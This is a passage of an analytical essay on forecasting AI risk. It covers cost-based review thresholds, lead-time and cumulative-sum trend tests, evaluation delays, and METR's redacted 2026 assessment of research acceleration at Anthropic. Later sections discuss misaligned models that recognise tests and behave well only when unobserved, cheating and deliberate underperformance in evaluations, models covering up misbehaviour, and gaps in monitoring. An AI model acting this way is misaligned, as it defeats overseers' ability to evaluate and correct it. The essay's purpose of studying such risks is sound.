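The lower levels also depend on how hard people look for deception. As more researchers study it, more of them will find it, and several findings are enough for level 2 even if the models haven't changed. American analysts of Iraq similarly mistook more frequent photographs for more activity. Heavy use also raises the number of incidents. If one session in a million produces a deceptive incident and people run ten million sessions a day, they should expect ten incidents a day even if control is entirely secure. The number of incidents per million sessions, measured by the same method each time, would be a better indicator.

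Level 5 avoids this problem because it describes the failure of control, but by then the planner no longer needs an indicator. Between the two extremes, the framework relies on the assumption that lesser misbehaviour comes before greater. Cold War analysts had better reason to make a similar assumption, since an army has to move its troops before it can invade. An AI system could escape control without first deceiving a customer. Nobody has observed a full loss of control, so the probability of seeing these behaviours before one is also a matter of judgement.

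An operator can test the assumption more directly by trying to use the controls. It could shut down a working system without notice, revoke its permissions, restore its data from a backup and record how long each step took. If control is secure, these drills should nearly always succeed, so a failure would be strong evidence that the assumption is false. A success is weaker evidence of control if the model could recognise the drill.

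## Setting the threshold: false alarms, missed changes and lead time

Once a forecaster has an indicator, she has to decide how far it must move before she reopens the assumption. If the threshold is too low, she will keep reviewing assumptions that are still true, and if it is too high, she may learn of a failure too late to respond.

### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that an assumption is false, F the cost of a false alarm (reviewing an assumption that turns out to be true) and M the cost of a miss (leaving a false one alone). If the forecaster reopens the assumption, she expects to lose (1 − p) × F. If she leaves it alone, she expects to lose p × M. Reopening is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

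p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a missed change is four times as harmful as a false alarm, a forecaster should reopen the assumption once the probability that it is false passes 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. Only the ratio matters, so she doesn't have to measure either harm separately.

The invented indicator with a likelihood ratio of 6 raised that probability from 10 to 40 percent, well over the 20 percent threshold for a review. A ratio of 2.25 would have been just enough. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent, and the same indicator wouldn't justify a review. A tripwire usually needs a higher threshold than a review does. If crossing it halted a project, and a mistaken halt rated 6 on the same scale of harm, the threshold would be 60 percent.

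Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. He stressed that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment even if it is probably legitimate.

Elkan also describes an easy mistake in setting the costs. In the cost table for a well-known dataset on German loan applicants, refusing a good customer cost the bank 1 and refusing a bad one cost nothing. The two entries should be equal, because the bank has the same cash after either refusal. A forecaster would make a similar mistake if she counted her analysts' time only when a review proved unnecessary. Suppose a review costs 1 whether or not the assumption has failed, and an unnoticed failure costs 5. When the assumption has failed, the review saves 5 − 1, so M is 4 and the bar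 is 20 percent.

That calculation assumes that the review will find the problem. If reviews find only half of all failures, a review saves 1.5 on average when an assumption has failed (half of 5, less the cost of 1). The threshold then rises to 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 percent, so an office whose reviews often miss failures has less reason to review frequently.

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the rule also requires calibrated probabilities, not scores that merely rank cases. If a forecaster gives a 15 percent chance of failure to assumptions that fail 25 percent of the time, she will leave them closed when she should reopen them. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes how to avoid this requirement by trying many cut-offs on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Few AI forecasters have enough past cases for that, because most of their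 assumptions haven't yet clearly held or failed.

Finally, the rule covers only two options, reviewing now or never, and leaves out waiting. A forecaster who will get another reading next month may lose little by waiting for it. The threshold should therefore be higher while she has time to wait, and fall as the deadline for a useful response approaches.

### Allowing time to respond

To find that moment, planners can work backwards. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how Dutch water planners do this. They start from the time when they expect a policy to reach its adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objectives. They then subtract the time needed to study, prepare and carry out the next measure. The result is a decision node, the latest moment at which someone can decide to start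 that measure and still have it ready.

For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, the forecaster can do the subtraction in doublings. If it doubles every T months and a response takes L months, it will double L ÷ T times during the response. So

threshold = critical level × 2^(−L/T).

Suppose a government office wants new safeguards working before AI systems reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about four working weeks, and needs eight months to put them in place. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, so the office has to start at 40 hours. If it doubles every three months, the office has to start at about 25 hours. (Both figures are above the 16 hours beyond which METR flags its measurements as less reliable, according to the website Globaia.)

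| Doubling time | 4-month response | 8-month response | 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63 hours | 25 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 80 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 7 months | 108 hours | 72 hours | 49 hours |

The threshold therefore depends on an assumed doubling time, which may itself be wrong. If the office chooses 40 hours and the doubling time turns out to be three months, the time horizon will reach 160 hours six months later, two months before the safeguards are ready. When they are ready, it will be about 254 hours. If the office instead chooses 25 hours and the doubling time is four months, the safeguards will be ready between two and three months early.

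The cost rule can help the office choose. If finishing late would cost four times as much as finishing early, the office should plan for a three-month doubling time once it thinks that figure has more than a 20 percent chance of being right, even if its best guess is four months.

The formula also assumes that the quantity passes through the lower values on its way up. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) discusses this premise in safety cases, a developer's structured arguments that a system is safe. These often rely on evaluators seeing precursor capabilities before dangerous ones. If a single new model raised the time horizon from 20 hours to 200, the office would see it cross the threshold and the critical level on the same day. Haasnoot and colleagues also note that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal, and that planners may have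 to decide on measures with a long lead time and severe consequences before any signal arrives.

### Detecting a change in trend

The threshold depends on the pace of progress, so the forecaster needs to notice when the pace changes. A single month rarely shows a change, and if she judges each month separately, she can dismiss every month of fast progress in turn.

The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting industrial output, adds the evidence up. Each month she calculates

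S = max(0, previous S + x − k),

where x is the month's reading and k is a reference value between the old pace and the pace she wants to detect. She raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Readings below k pull S down, and it can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a credit that would hide a later change.

Suppose a forecaster tracks a capability index that has been gaining 1.2 points a month, about the pace of the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index since September 2024 (14 points a year, according to Epoch AI). She wants to know if the pace doubles to 2.4 points a month, so she sets k halfway between the two, at 1.8. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, that a test using the halfway value detects a change of the chosen size faster than any other test with the same rate of false alarms.

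At the old pace, each month would subtract 0.6 from S, but S cannot go below zero, so it stays there. At the new pace, with no noise, S rises by 0.6 a month. A limit of h = 1.2 gives an alarm in month three, when S rises from 1.2 to 1.8 and first exceeds the limit. A limit of h = 3 gives an alarm in month six, when S rises from 3 to 3.6.

After an alarm, she can also estimate when the change began by taking the month after S was last at zero. In the review, she can then ask whether the company opened a new data centre that month or began training its models in a new way.

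k determines which changes the test can find. If the pace rose by only 40 percent, to 1.68 points a month, each reading would still be below 1.8, and without noise the test would never raise an alarm. METR's estimates for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, about 2 or 1.4 depending on which companies' models it included, fell on both sides of this line. Detecting smaller accelerations requires a lower k, which makes false alarms more common unless the forecaster also raises h.

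She may also want to detect a slowdown, using a second test that adds up readings below a lower reference value. Together, the two tests raise false alarms more often than either alone. In Bourazas's example, each test must average 400 readings between false alarms for the pair to average 200.

### What noise does to the two limits

Without noise, h = 1.2 is better than h = 3 because it detects the doubling three months sooner and neither limit gives a false alarm. But real readings are noisy. For the first reasoning models in Epoch AI's table, the 90 percent intervals around each score are about 3 to 5 points wide, which is more than two months' progress at the old pace. If the errors in two models' scores were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of roughly 1.2 to 2.2 points.

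The statistician David Siegmund found a formula for the average wait before an alarm, which Bourazas describes as quite accurate for small and moderate k. Divide h by the standard deviation of the noise to get h′, and divide the distance from the current average up to k by the same number to get k′. Then

average wait ≈ (e^b − b − 1) ÷ (2k′²), where b = 2k′ × (h′ + 1.166).

With noise of 1.2 points and the pace unchanged, k is 0.6 points above the average, so k′ is 0.5. For h = 3, h′ is 2.5 and b is about 3.67, and the formula gives an average wait of about 69 months before a false alarm. After the pace doubles, the average is above k, so k′ is −0.5 and the average wait for an alarm is 5.4 months. The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels.

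| Noise in each monthly reading | h = 3: wait for a false alarm | h = 3: time to detect a doubling | h = 1.2: wait for a false alarm | h = 1.2: time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | Thousands of years | 5.7 months | About 23 years | 2.7 months |
| 1.2 points | 69 months | 5.4 months | 11 months | 2.6 months |
| 2.4 points | 9 months | 4.1 months | 4 months | 2.1 months |

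With little noise, the lower limit is still the better choice. With moderate noise, it gives a false alarm about once a year, which may be acceptable if a review takes an analyst a week. With heavy noise, false alarms at either limit take only about twice as long to arrive as true ones, so an alarm is much weaker evidence that the pace has changed.

She can restore reliability by raising h, but the test then takes longer to detect a real change. To average 100 months between false alarms with noise of 1.2 points, she needs h to be about 3.4, and the test takes six months on average to detect a doubling. With noise of 2.4 points, she needs h to be about 10.6, and detection takes 15 months. If she needs eight months to respond, better measurements may help her more than a better choice of h.

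The cost rule gives another way to choose h. If the noise follows a bell curve, each value of S corresponds to a likelihood ratio in favour of the faster pace. With noise of 1.2 points, the ratio is about 2.7 at S = 1.2 and about 12 at S = 3. A forecaster who began with a 10 percent chance that the pace had doubled would raise it to about 23 percent in the first case and 58 percent in the second. The lower limit is therefore close to the 20 percent bar, and the higher one suits someone for whom both mistakes are about equally harmful. These percentages are somewhat too high, because resetting S to zero starts the sum at whichever month makes the evidence for the faster pace look strongest.

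These waits are averages, and a single run can differ a lot from them. In one of Bourazas's examples, the test detects a small shift in the third sample after it happens. A shift of that size would take about 22 samples to detect on average, according to Siegmund's formula.

The formula also treats the errors in different months as independent. Bourazas shows that a test that should give a false alarm about once in 200 readings gives one about every 38 readings when half of each month's deviation carries over to the next. When a high reading tends to follow a low one, the average wait for a false alarm rises to 743 readings.

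Both patterns can occur in AI data. If one model's score is too high by luck, the gain leading up to it looks too large and the next gain looks too small. AI companies also release models at irregular intervals, so a monthly series has long flat stretches with sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes one remedy, which is to draw straight lines between record-setting models so that more frequent releases don't automatically look like faster progress. But the lines give neighbouring months the same gain, which makes false alarms more likely, and forecasters can't draw each line until the next record-setting model comes out.

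### A change that forecasters can check

The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts its growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to October 2024.

Suppose a forecaster had been running the test in early 2024, tuned to detect a doubling of the old pace, with k at 1 point a month. The new pace of 1.25 points a month would have added 0.25 to S each month. Without noise, h = 1.2 would have given an alarm in the fifth month, around August 2024, and h = 3 in the thirteenth, around April 2025. If she needed eight months to respond, she would have been finishing around April 2025 with the lower limit, but only starting then with the higher one.

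This reconstruction makes the test look better than it would have at the time, because Epoch AI fitted its trends afterwards, using data from later models. Epoch AI also warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Analysts disagree about when the change happened. A contributor to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the start of METR's faster trend in February or March 2024. That was months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the model that many people would have named as the cause. A forecaster who waited for an obvious cause before accepting the change would have been at least half a year late.

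Real accelerations may also be gradual. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges this in discussing its own method, which looks for a single break. Suppose the pace in the earlier example starts at 1.2 points a month and rises by 0.1 each month, doubling after a year. S stays at zero for the first six months. A limit of 1.2 triggers an alarm in month 11, just before the pace has doubled, and a limit of 3 triggers one in month 14, just after.

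### Weak and strong signals in Dutch flood planning

Climate planners have worked on this trade-off for longer than AI forecasters have. The Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from flooding and water shortages, maps several adaptation pathways rather than committing to one plan for the century. The pathways are alternative sequences of measures, such as higher dikes, wider rivers and bigger pumps, and each one branches where a measure will stop being enough. A Signal Group of ten experts in climate, water and the economy watches for signals that a branch is approaching.

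Haasnoot and colleagues require a signal to come early enough to prepare and carry out the next measure, and to be reliable enough that false and missed alarms are unlikely. These requirements often conflict. People care most about floods, but extreme floods are so rare that a trend in them takes a very long time to detect. Changes in average summer river flow are easier to detect, so they can serve as a proxy for changes in the extremes. Global sea level is less noisy than sea level along the Dutch coast, so it should also give an earlier signal. Alarms that warn operators they may have to close a storm surge barrier can be another proxy, because they are more frequent than closures.

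Indicators close to the cause tend to give earlier signals, while indicators close to the harm are more persuasive to officials because they concern what officials are responsible for. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend watching both kinds and correcting for the overlap between them. For AI, a capability index is closer to the cause and a count of damaging incidents is closer to the harm.

Before relying on their indicators, the Dutch team tested some of them on many simulated weather histories in which the climate warms by 4°C by 2100. They checked when each indicator would show a trend that was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. In half of the histories, the trend in rainfall shortage became significant by some point between about 2025 and 2035, and the trend in average summer river flow by about 2035 to 2045. Either signal is early enough only if it leaves time to build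 the next measure before the present water supply becomes inadequate.

They suggest treating a trend with a p-value below 5 percent as a strong signal, one between 5 and 15 percent as moderate, and one between 15 and 25 percent as weak. At the 25 percent level, a test would find a trend by chance in a quarter of the histories that had none. That is far too unreliable to justify rebuilding a dike, but it may justify studying one. They accept that a government might act on a weak signal if the danger is serious and a large measure would take 20 or 30 years, especially if projections support the signal.

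An AI forecaster could copy this by using two limits on the same index. Crossing h = 1.2 would start a review and cheap preparation, and crossing h = 3 would release money for the expensive safeguards. The preparation shortens the remaining lead time, so the office can wait for the stronger signal.

The Delta Programme's early warning about faster sea-level rise led to more research but didn't immediately change the plan. TEPCO also responded to its tsunami calculation by asking for more research. The Dutch have an advantage because their decision node sets a deadline for the research, although a government could still ignore it.

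The programme hadn't yet put its monitoring system into regular use when Haasnoot and colleagues wrote, so they describe a careful design but can't say whether it works. The programme had also defined its signals only as the appearance of a trend, without numerical thresholds. Some of the people consulted doubted that they needed the system, since the programme already reviewed its plans every six years. Climate planners can simulate false alarms from long records of natural variability, but the record for AI covers only a few years. An AI forecaster can still follow the advice of *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* and test, before adopting a plan, whether its monitoring would allow a response in time. She could simulate a few thousand histories with and without a doubling, and count the late and false alarms.

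### Delays from the evaluations themselves

Evaluations can be systematically late as well as noisy, because a test can reveal a capability only if someone has built and paid for that test. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They arrange tests along a scale of danger and estimate how dangerous a system is from the highest level at which it succeeds. They assume that a system always fails tests beyond its ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

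Let r be the sensitivity of the tests, which is higher when there are more or better tests at a given level. If r is the same at every level, the chance of having detected that a system has crossed a threshold is

1 − e^(−r × d),

where d is how far the system has gone past the threshold. At the moment of crossing, d is zero and so is the chance of detection. For illustration, measure d in doublings of the time horizon and set r at 1. The chance of detection is then 63 percent after one doubling, and it takes 2.3 doublings to reach 90 percent. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about nine months. Tripling the sensitivity would cut it to three.

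Bova and colleagues expect the delay to grow if evaluators have no good tests for the levels AI systems are about to reach. They recommend dividing the money between tests near the current frontier, which keep the estimate up to date, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late detection can be. They also point out that competition between AI companies can discourage them from investing in tests or acting on the results.

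*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how a tight budget would delay detection. Bova used METR's data to project AI systems' ability at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030, with the time horizon doubling about every seven months. He also estimated that the cost of running a model on a task roughly doubles when the task takes a person twice as long.

In the simulation, a full evaluation includes tasks that a system completes between 10 and 90 percent of the time. When the budget falls short, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. Suppose the tasks in a full evaluation ranged from one hour to 64 hours, with equal numbers in each doubling of length. Because long tasks use much more of the budget, half the budget would still cover all tasks up to about 32 hours, and an eighth would cover those up to about nine hours.

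Bova set the capability threshold at a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours. He describes this as roughly two weeks, which includes nights and weekends. For a person, it is more than seven working weeks. He then ran the evaluation many times at each date and compared two ways of reading the results. One was the curve-fitting method that METR uses for time horizons. The other, his version of current practice, was a weighted score that adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight.

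METR's method detected the crossing at about the right time even with large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, evaluators detected the crossing late and became increasingly likely to miss it for the entire simulation. This is because the weighted score includes no credit for hard tasks that nobody ran, whereas METR's fitted curve can estimate performance on them from the easier ones.

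The curve may do less well in practice. Bova simulated results from curves of the same type that METR's method fits and gave them all the same slope, although he found that slopes in the real data varied considerably. A curve fitted to short tasks will give a false alarm if real performance falls off sharply on long ones, and a late alarm if performance holds up better than the curve predicts. He also calculated the typical delay only from runs in which the evaluators eventually detected the crossing, so his figure for the weighted score understates the problem.

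Bova's seven-month doubling time makes the results look better than they would at today's faster pace. During a six-month delay, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 if it doubles every seven months, but by 2.8 if it doubles every four. The cost of a full evaluation also doubles each time the time horizon does, so evaluators would need to multiply their budget by about 3.3 a year with a seven-month doubling time and by eight with a four-month one.

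A forecaster can allow for late detection by adding the expected delay to the response time in the lead-time formula. If the office that needed eight months to respond also expects its evaluators to be six months late, it has to plan for 14 months. With a four-month doubling time, its threshold falls from 40 hours to about 14. At that threshold, it will start work on some safeguards years before they turn out to be needed. It could avoid some of this early work by paying for the long tasks.

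## When the deciding variable cannot be observed

More funding for long evaluation tasks would let evaluators detect some capabilities sooner, but it won't help if the forecaster would see the same evidence whether her assumption was true or false.

The hypothetical indicator from earlier had a 60 percent chance of appearing if the assumption about research speed was false, and a 10 percent chance if it was true. Suppose an AI company now conceals five-sixths of the signals that would appear if the assumption were false. The forecaster then has a 10 percent chance of seeing the indicator if the assumption is false (0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1), the same as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance that the assumption is false stays at 10 percent whether or not she sees the indicator, and no threshold can fix this.

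Secrecy can make the indicator worthless if the company hides signals mainly when the assumption has failed. If it hides only half of those signals, the ratio is still 3, and seeing the indicator raises the chance of failure to 25 percent. If it hides 95 percent of them, the indicator appears more often when the assumption is true, so a forecaster who knows this should find it slightly reassuring. If the company instead hides five-sixths of all signals, whether or not the assumption has failed, the ratio stays at 6. The forecaster will see the indicator in only 2.5 percent of cases instead of 15, but it will be just as strong evidence as before.

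Even when nobody conceals a variable, it can become unobservable because the method that used to measure it reaches its limit. For some variables, such as whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended, there may be no reliable method.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's staff can estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research, but outsiders have had little evidence for such an estimate. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

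METR's estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and surveys of how much AI helped. In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share. METR accepted no payment but was given free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

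Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range given earlier, 1.1 to 2.9, came from changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which figure in that range is right.

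Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for why the estimate is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that the company hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An outsider using the same method with only public models would have got a lower estimate.

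METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, so even full access to the company wouldn't have given METR a settled answer.

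The running assumption is that AI speeds up research by less than a factor of two. If the overall pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI has sped up research by a factor of about 1.8, and the assumption narrowly holds. With the same share, AI's speedup would be about 1.2 if the overall pace had risen by a factor of 1.3, and 2.6 if it had tripled. METR's range is wide enough that the assumption could be comfortably true or clearly false.

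### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi. Anthropic left the main conclusions alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

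Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

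The argument is partly reasonable. If AI has made research dangerously fast, a published account of how it did so could be dangerous too. But secrecy for safety reasons makes a forecaster's job harder, because the company has more to hide the further her assumption has failed. Commercial secrecy is less of a problem, since a company has reason to protect its methods whether they doubled its pace or raised it by a tenth. She can't tell from a missing paragraph which reason applied, so the redactions are weak evidence either way.

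The forecaster does have METR's verdict. Suppose METR would report a doubling 70 percent of the time if the pace had doubled and 20 percent of the time if it hadn't. A report of a doubling would then raise her estimate of the chance that it happened from 10 percent to 28 percent. thezvi says the METR team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which is some reason to trust the finding, since it didn't confirm what they already believed. But she needs the redacted evidence to judge whether 20 percent is the right false positive rate.

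The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the factor below two. METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

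In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 0.3. If the estimate is 1.3, there is about a 1 percent chance that the true factor exceeds two. If it is 1.97, the chance is about 46 percent, or somewhat less if the company has reason to think its estimate is too high. The company could truthfully report "less than 2" in either case, and could keep doing so until it crossed the threshold, so a forecaster with a threshold of two needs the estimate and its range.

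### Beyond the range of the tests

METR publishes its time horizons, but it can't reliably measure those above 16 hours. In May 2026 it reported the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". It later cautioned that its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust.

Time horizon estimates become unstable as a model nears the limit of a test. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take a person 16 hours, and each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success. A model that completes eight out of ten of the longest tasks has odds of 4 to 1. Two more doublings would make the odds even, so its estimated 50 percent time horizon is 64 hours. If it completes nine, the estimate is 144 hours. If it completes all ten, the results set no upper limit on the estimate.

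How evaluators treat cheating can matter as much. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating during METR's evaluation. Suppose that two of the eight successes in the invented test involved cheating. The time horizon is 64 hours if evaluators count those two as successes, 48 if they leave them out and 24 if they count them as failures. The government office that planned to start work on safeguards at 40 hours would have to start under the first two rules and wait under the third, so it should choose the rule before it sees the results.

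If evaluators report only that a model's time horizon is "at least 16 hours", the office can't tell whether the model has passed 40 hours, because the report would be the same for a time horizon of 20 hours or 200. RAND's suggested trigger, multiweek software projects, is also above the range the evaluators can measure.

Companies can have the same problem with their own tests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

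Controlled trials are also becoming harder to run. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. METR began a follow-up but couldn't get reliable results, partly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which the comparison required. Repeated randomised trials of coding speed were one of the indicators from the pre-mortem, but they may become impractical just when AI is useful enough for their results to matter.

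Evaluators can respond by writing longer tasks, but timing one person on a 160-hour task takes four working weeks, and a credible test needs many tasks and several people. If the time horizon doubles every four months, tasks that were long enough when the designers began may be too short by the time they finish.

### Alignment and tests that a model recognises

Developers look for misalignment by testing how a model behaves, for example by giving it a chance to deceive its operators. A misaligned model that recognises the test could behave well until it thinks nobody is checking. If it recognised every test and behaved well, it would be as likely to pass as an aligned model, and passing would provide no evidence of alignment.

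Nobody has shown that current models come close to that extreme, but the OpenAI and Apollo Research tests mentioned earlier suggest that recognition somewhat weakens the evidence.

Running more tests may not help if the tests are alike. Suppose a misaligned model fails to recognise one test in 100 and misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. Each test then has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it. If the tests are independent, the model would pass 1,000 in a row only 0.7 percent of the time, so a clean record would be strong evidence of alignment. But evaluators often write many tests to the same pattern. If a model that recognises one of them recognises them all, the other 999 passes add almost nothing to the first. A forecaster should ask how many different kinds of test the model passed.

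A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If a model deceives its operators even though it may suspect a test, that is good evidence that it is willing to deceive them. So tests can reveal misalignment in a model that doesn't hide it well, but they are much less able to show that a model with a clean record is safe.

Developers also have evidence from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR used an AI review of that reasoning to help judge whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and concluded that it probably wasn't. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR expected this approach to need considerable work as models improved. It also depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, which is hard to verify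 from the text alone.

Monitoring a model during real work reduces the problem of test recognition, since the model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic has published figures from its most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 AI agents were working at once in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 of the agents' decisions, and a separate system escalated about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

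Those figures would be reassuring if the monitors caught nearly everything, but the 50 cases a week that reach reviewers don't show how many were missed. They could be 90 percent of about 56 cases that the second system should have escalated, or 10 percent of 500. METR tested the monitoring at Anthropic and later, with a Redwood Research employee, at OpenAI. Each test lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October METR also warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. If so, a fall in detected cases could mean that models had become better behaved or better at hiding misbehaviour.

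Researchers may eventually learn to measure alignment by identifying a model's aims from its internal workings. Until they do, a model's good behaviour in tests gives little support to a plan that depends on the model being aligned.

### Watching several proxies

When forecasters can't measure a variable, they usually watch a proxy, a quantity that tends to move with it. AI research speed has many proxies, and their values vary widely.

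Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies more than a doubling of each researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and let them do it three times as fast. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR gave those polls little weight.

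| Proxy for research speed | Value | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 rate | AI may write longer or less useful code |
| Value of work in METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 times | People may misjudge what AI adds |
| Speed of work in METR's survey | 3 times | Faster work isn't always more valuable |
| Slack polls at Anthropic | 12 times | People answered quickly and informally |
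| Research that Claude leads at Anthropic | 26 percent, up from under 1 percent in six months | AI systems helped rate the work |
| Growth in benchmark scores at Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check |

The largest and smallest numbers don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Suppose researchers spend half of a project writing code and analysing results, and the other half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first half 12 times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast. A forecaster who averaged 12 and 1.9 would get a number that measured neither the staff's speedup nor the company's.

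Most of the proxies also share a source of error. Heavy use of AI would increase the amount of code, the staff's estimates and the share of work that Claude leads, even if Anthropic's models improved no faster than before. Together, these three proxies are strong evidence that Anthropic uses AI heavily, which few people doubt. Benchmark growth is more informative because it measures the resulting models. An apparent acceleration in benchmark results could still depend on how the data are prepared, so Epoch AI prepares the data for each of several capability measures in four ways.

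Four of the six indicators come from inside Anthropic, so they don't solve the problem of access for outsiders. Public models, job advertisements and spending on data centres can be watched from outside and are harder to fake, but they are less direct evidence of research speed.

### Evaluators with access, and compulsory reports

Outside evaluators can see information that the public can't, but so far companies have decided how much evaluators can see and publish. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and its assessment of research speed show how much the terms of access and publication can vary.

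METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work. It concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. It extensively redacted only the assessment of research speed, for which METR had far more access. A company may well give an evaluator more access on condition that less of the evaluation is made public.

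That exchange can be worthwhile, because it gives outsiders a well-informed estimate, though one they can't check, when they would otherwise have had only a public statement that the factor was below two. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next visit has some reason to avoid offending it. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations, not by payments from AI companies. The arrangement also didn't stop METR from publishing a finding that was uncomfortable for Anthropic in this instance.

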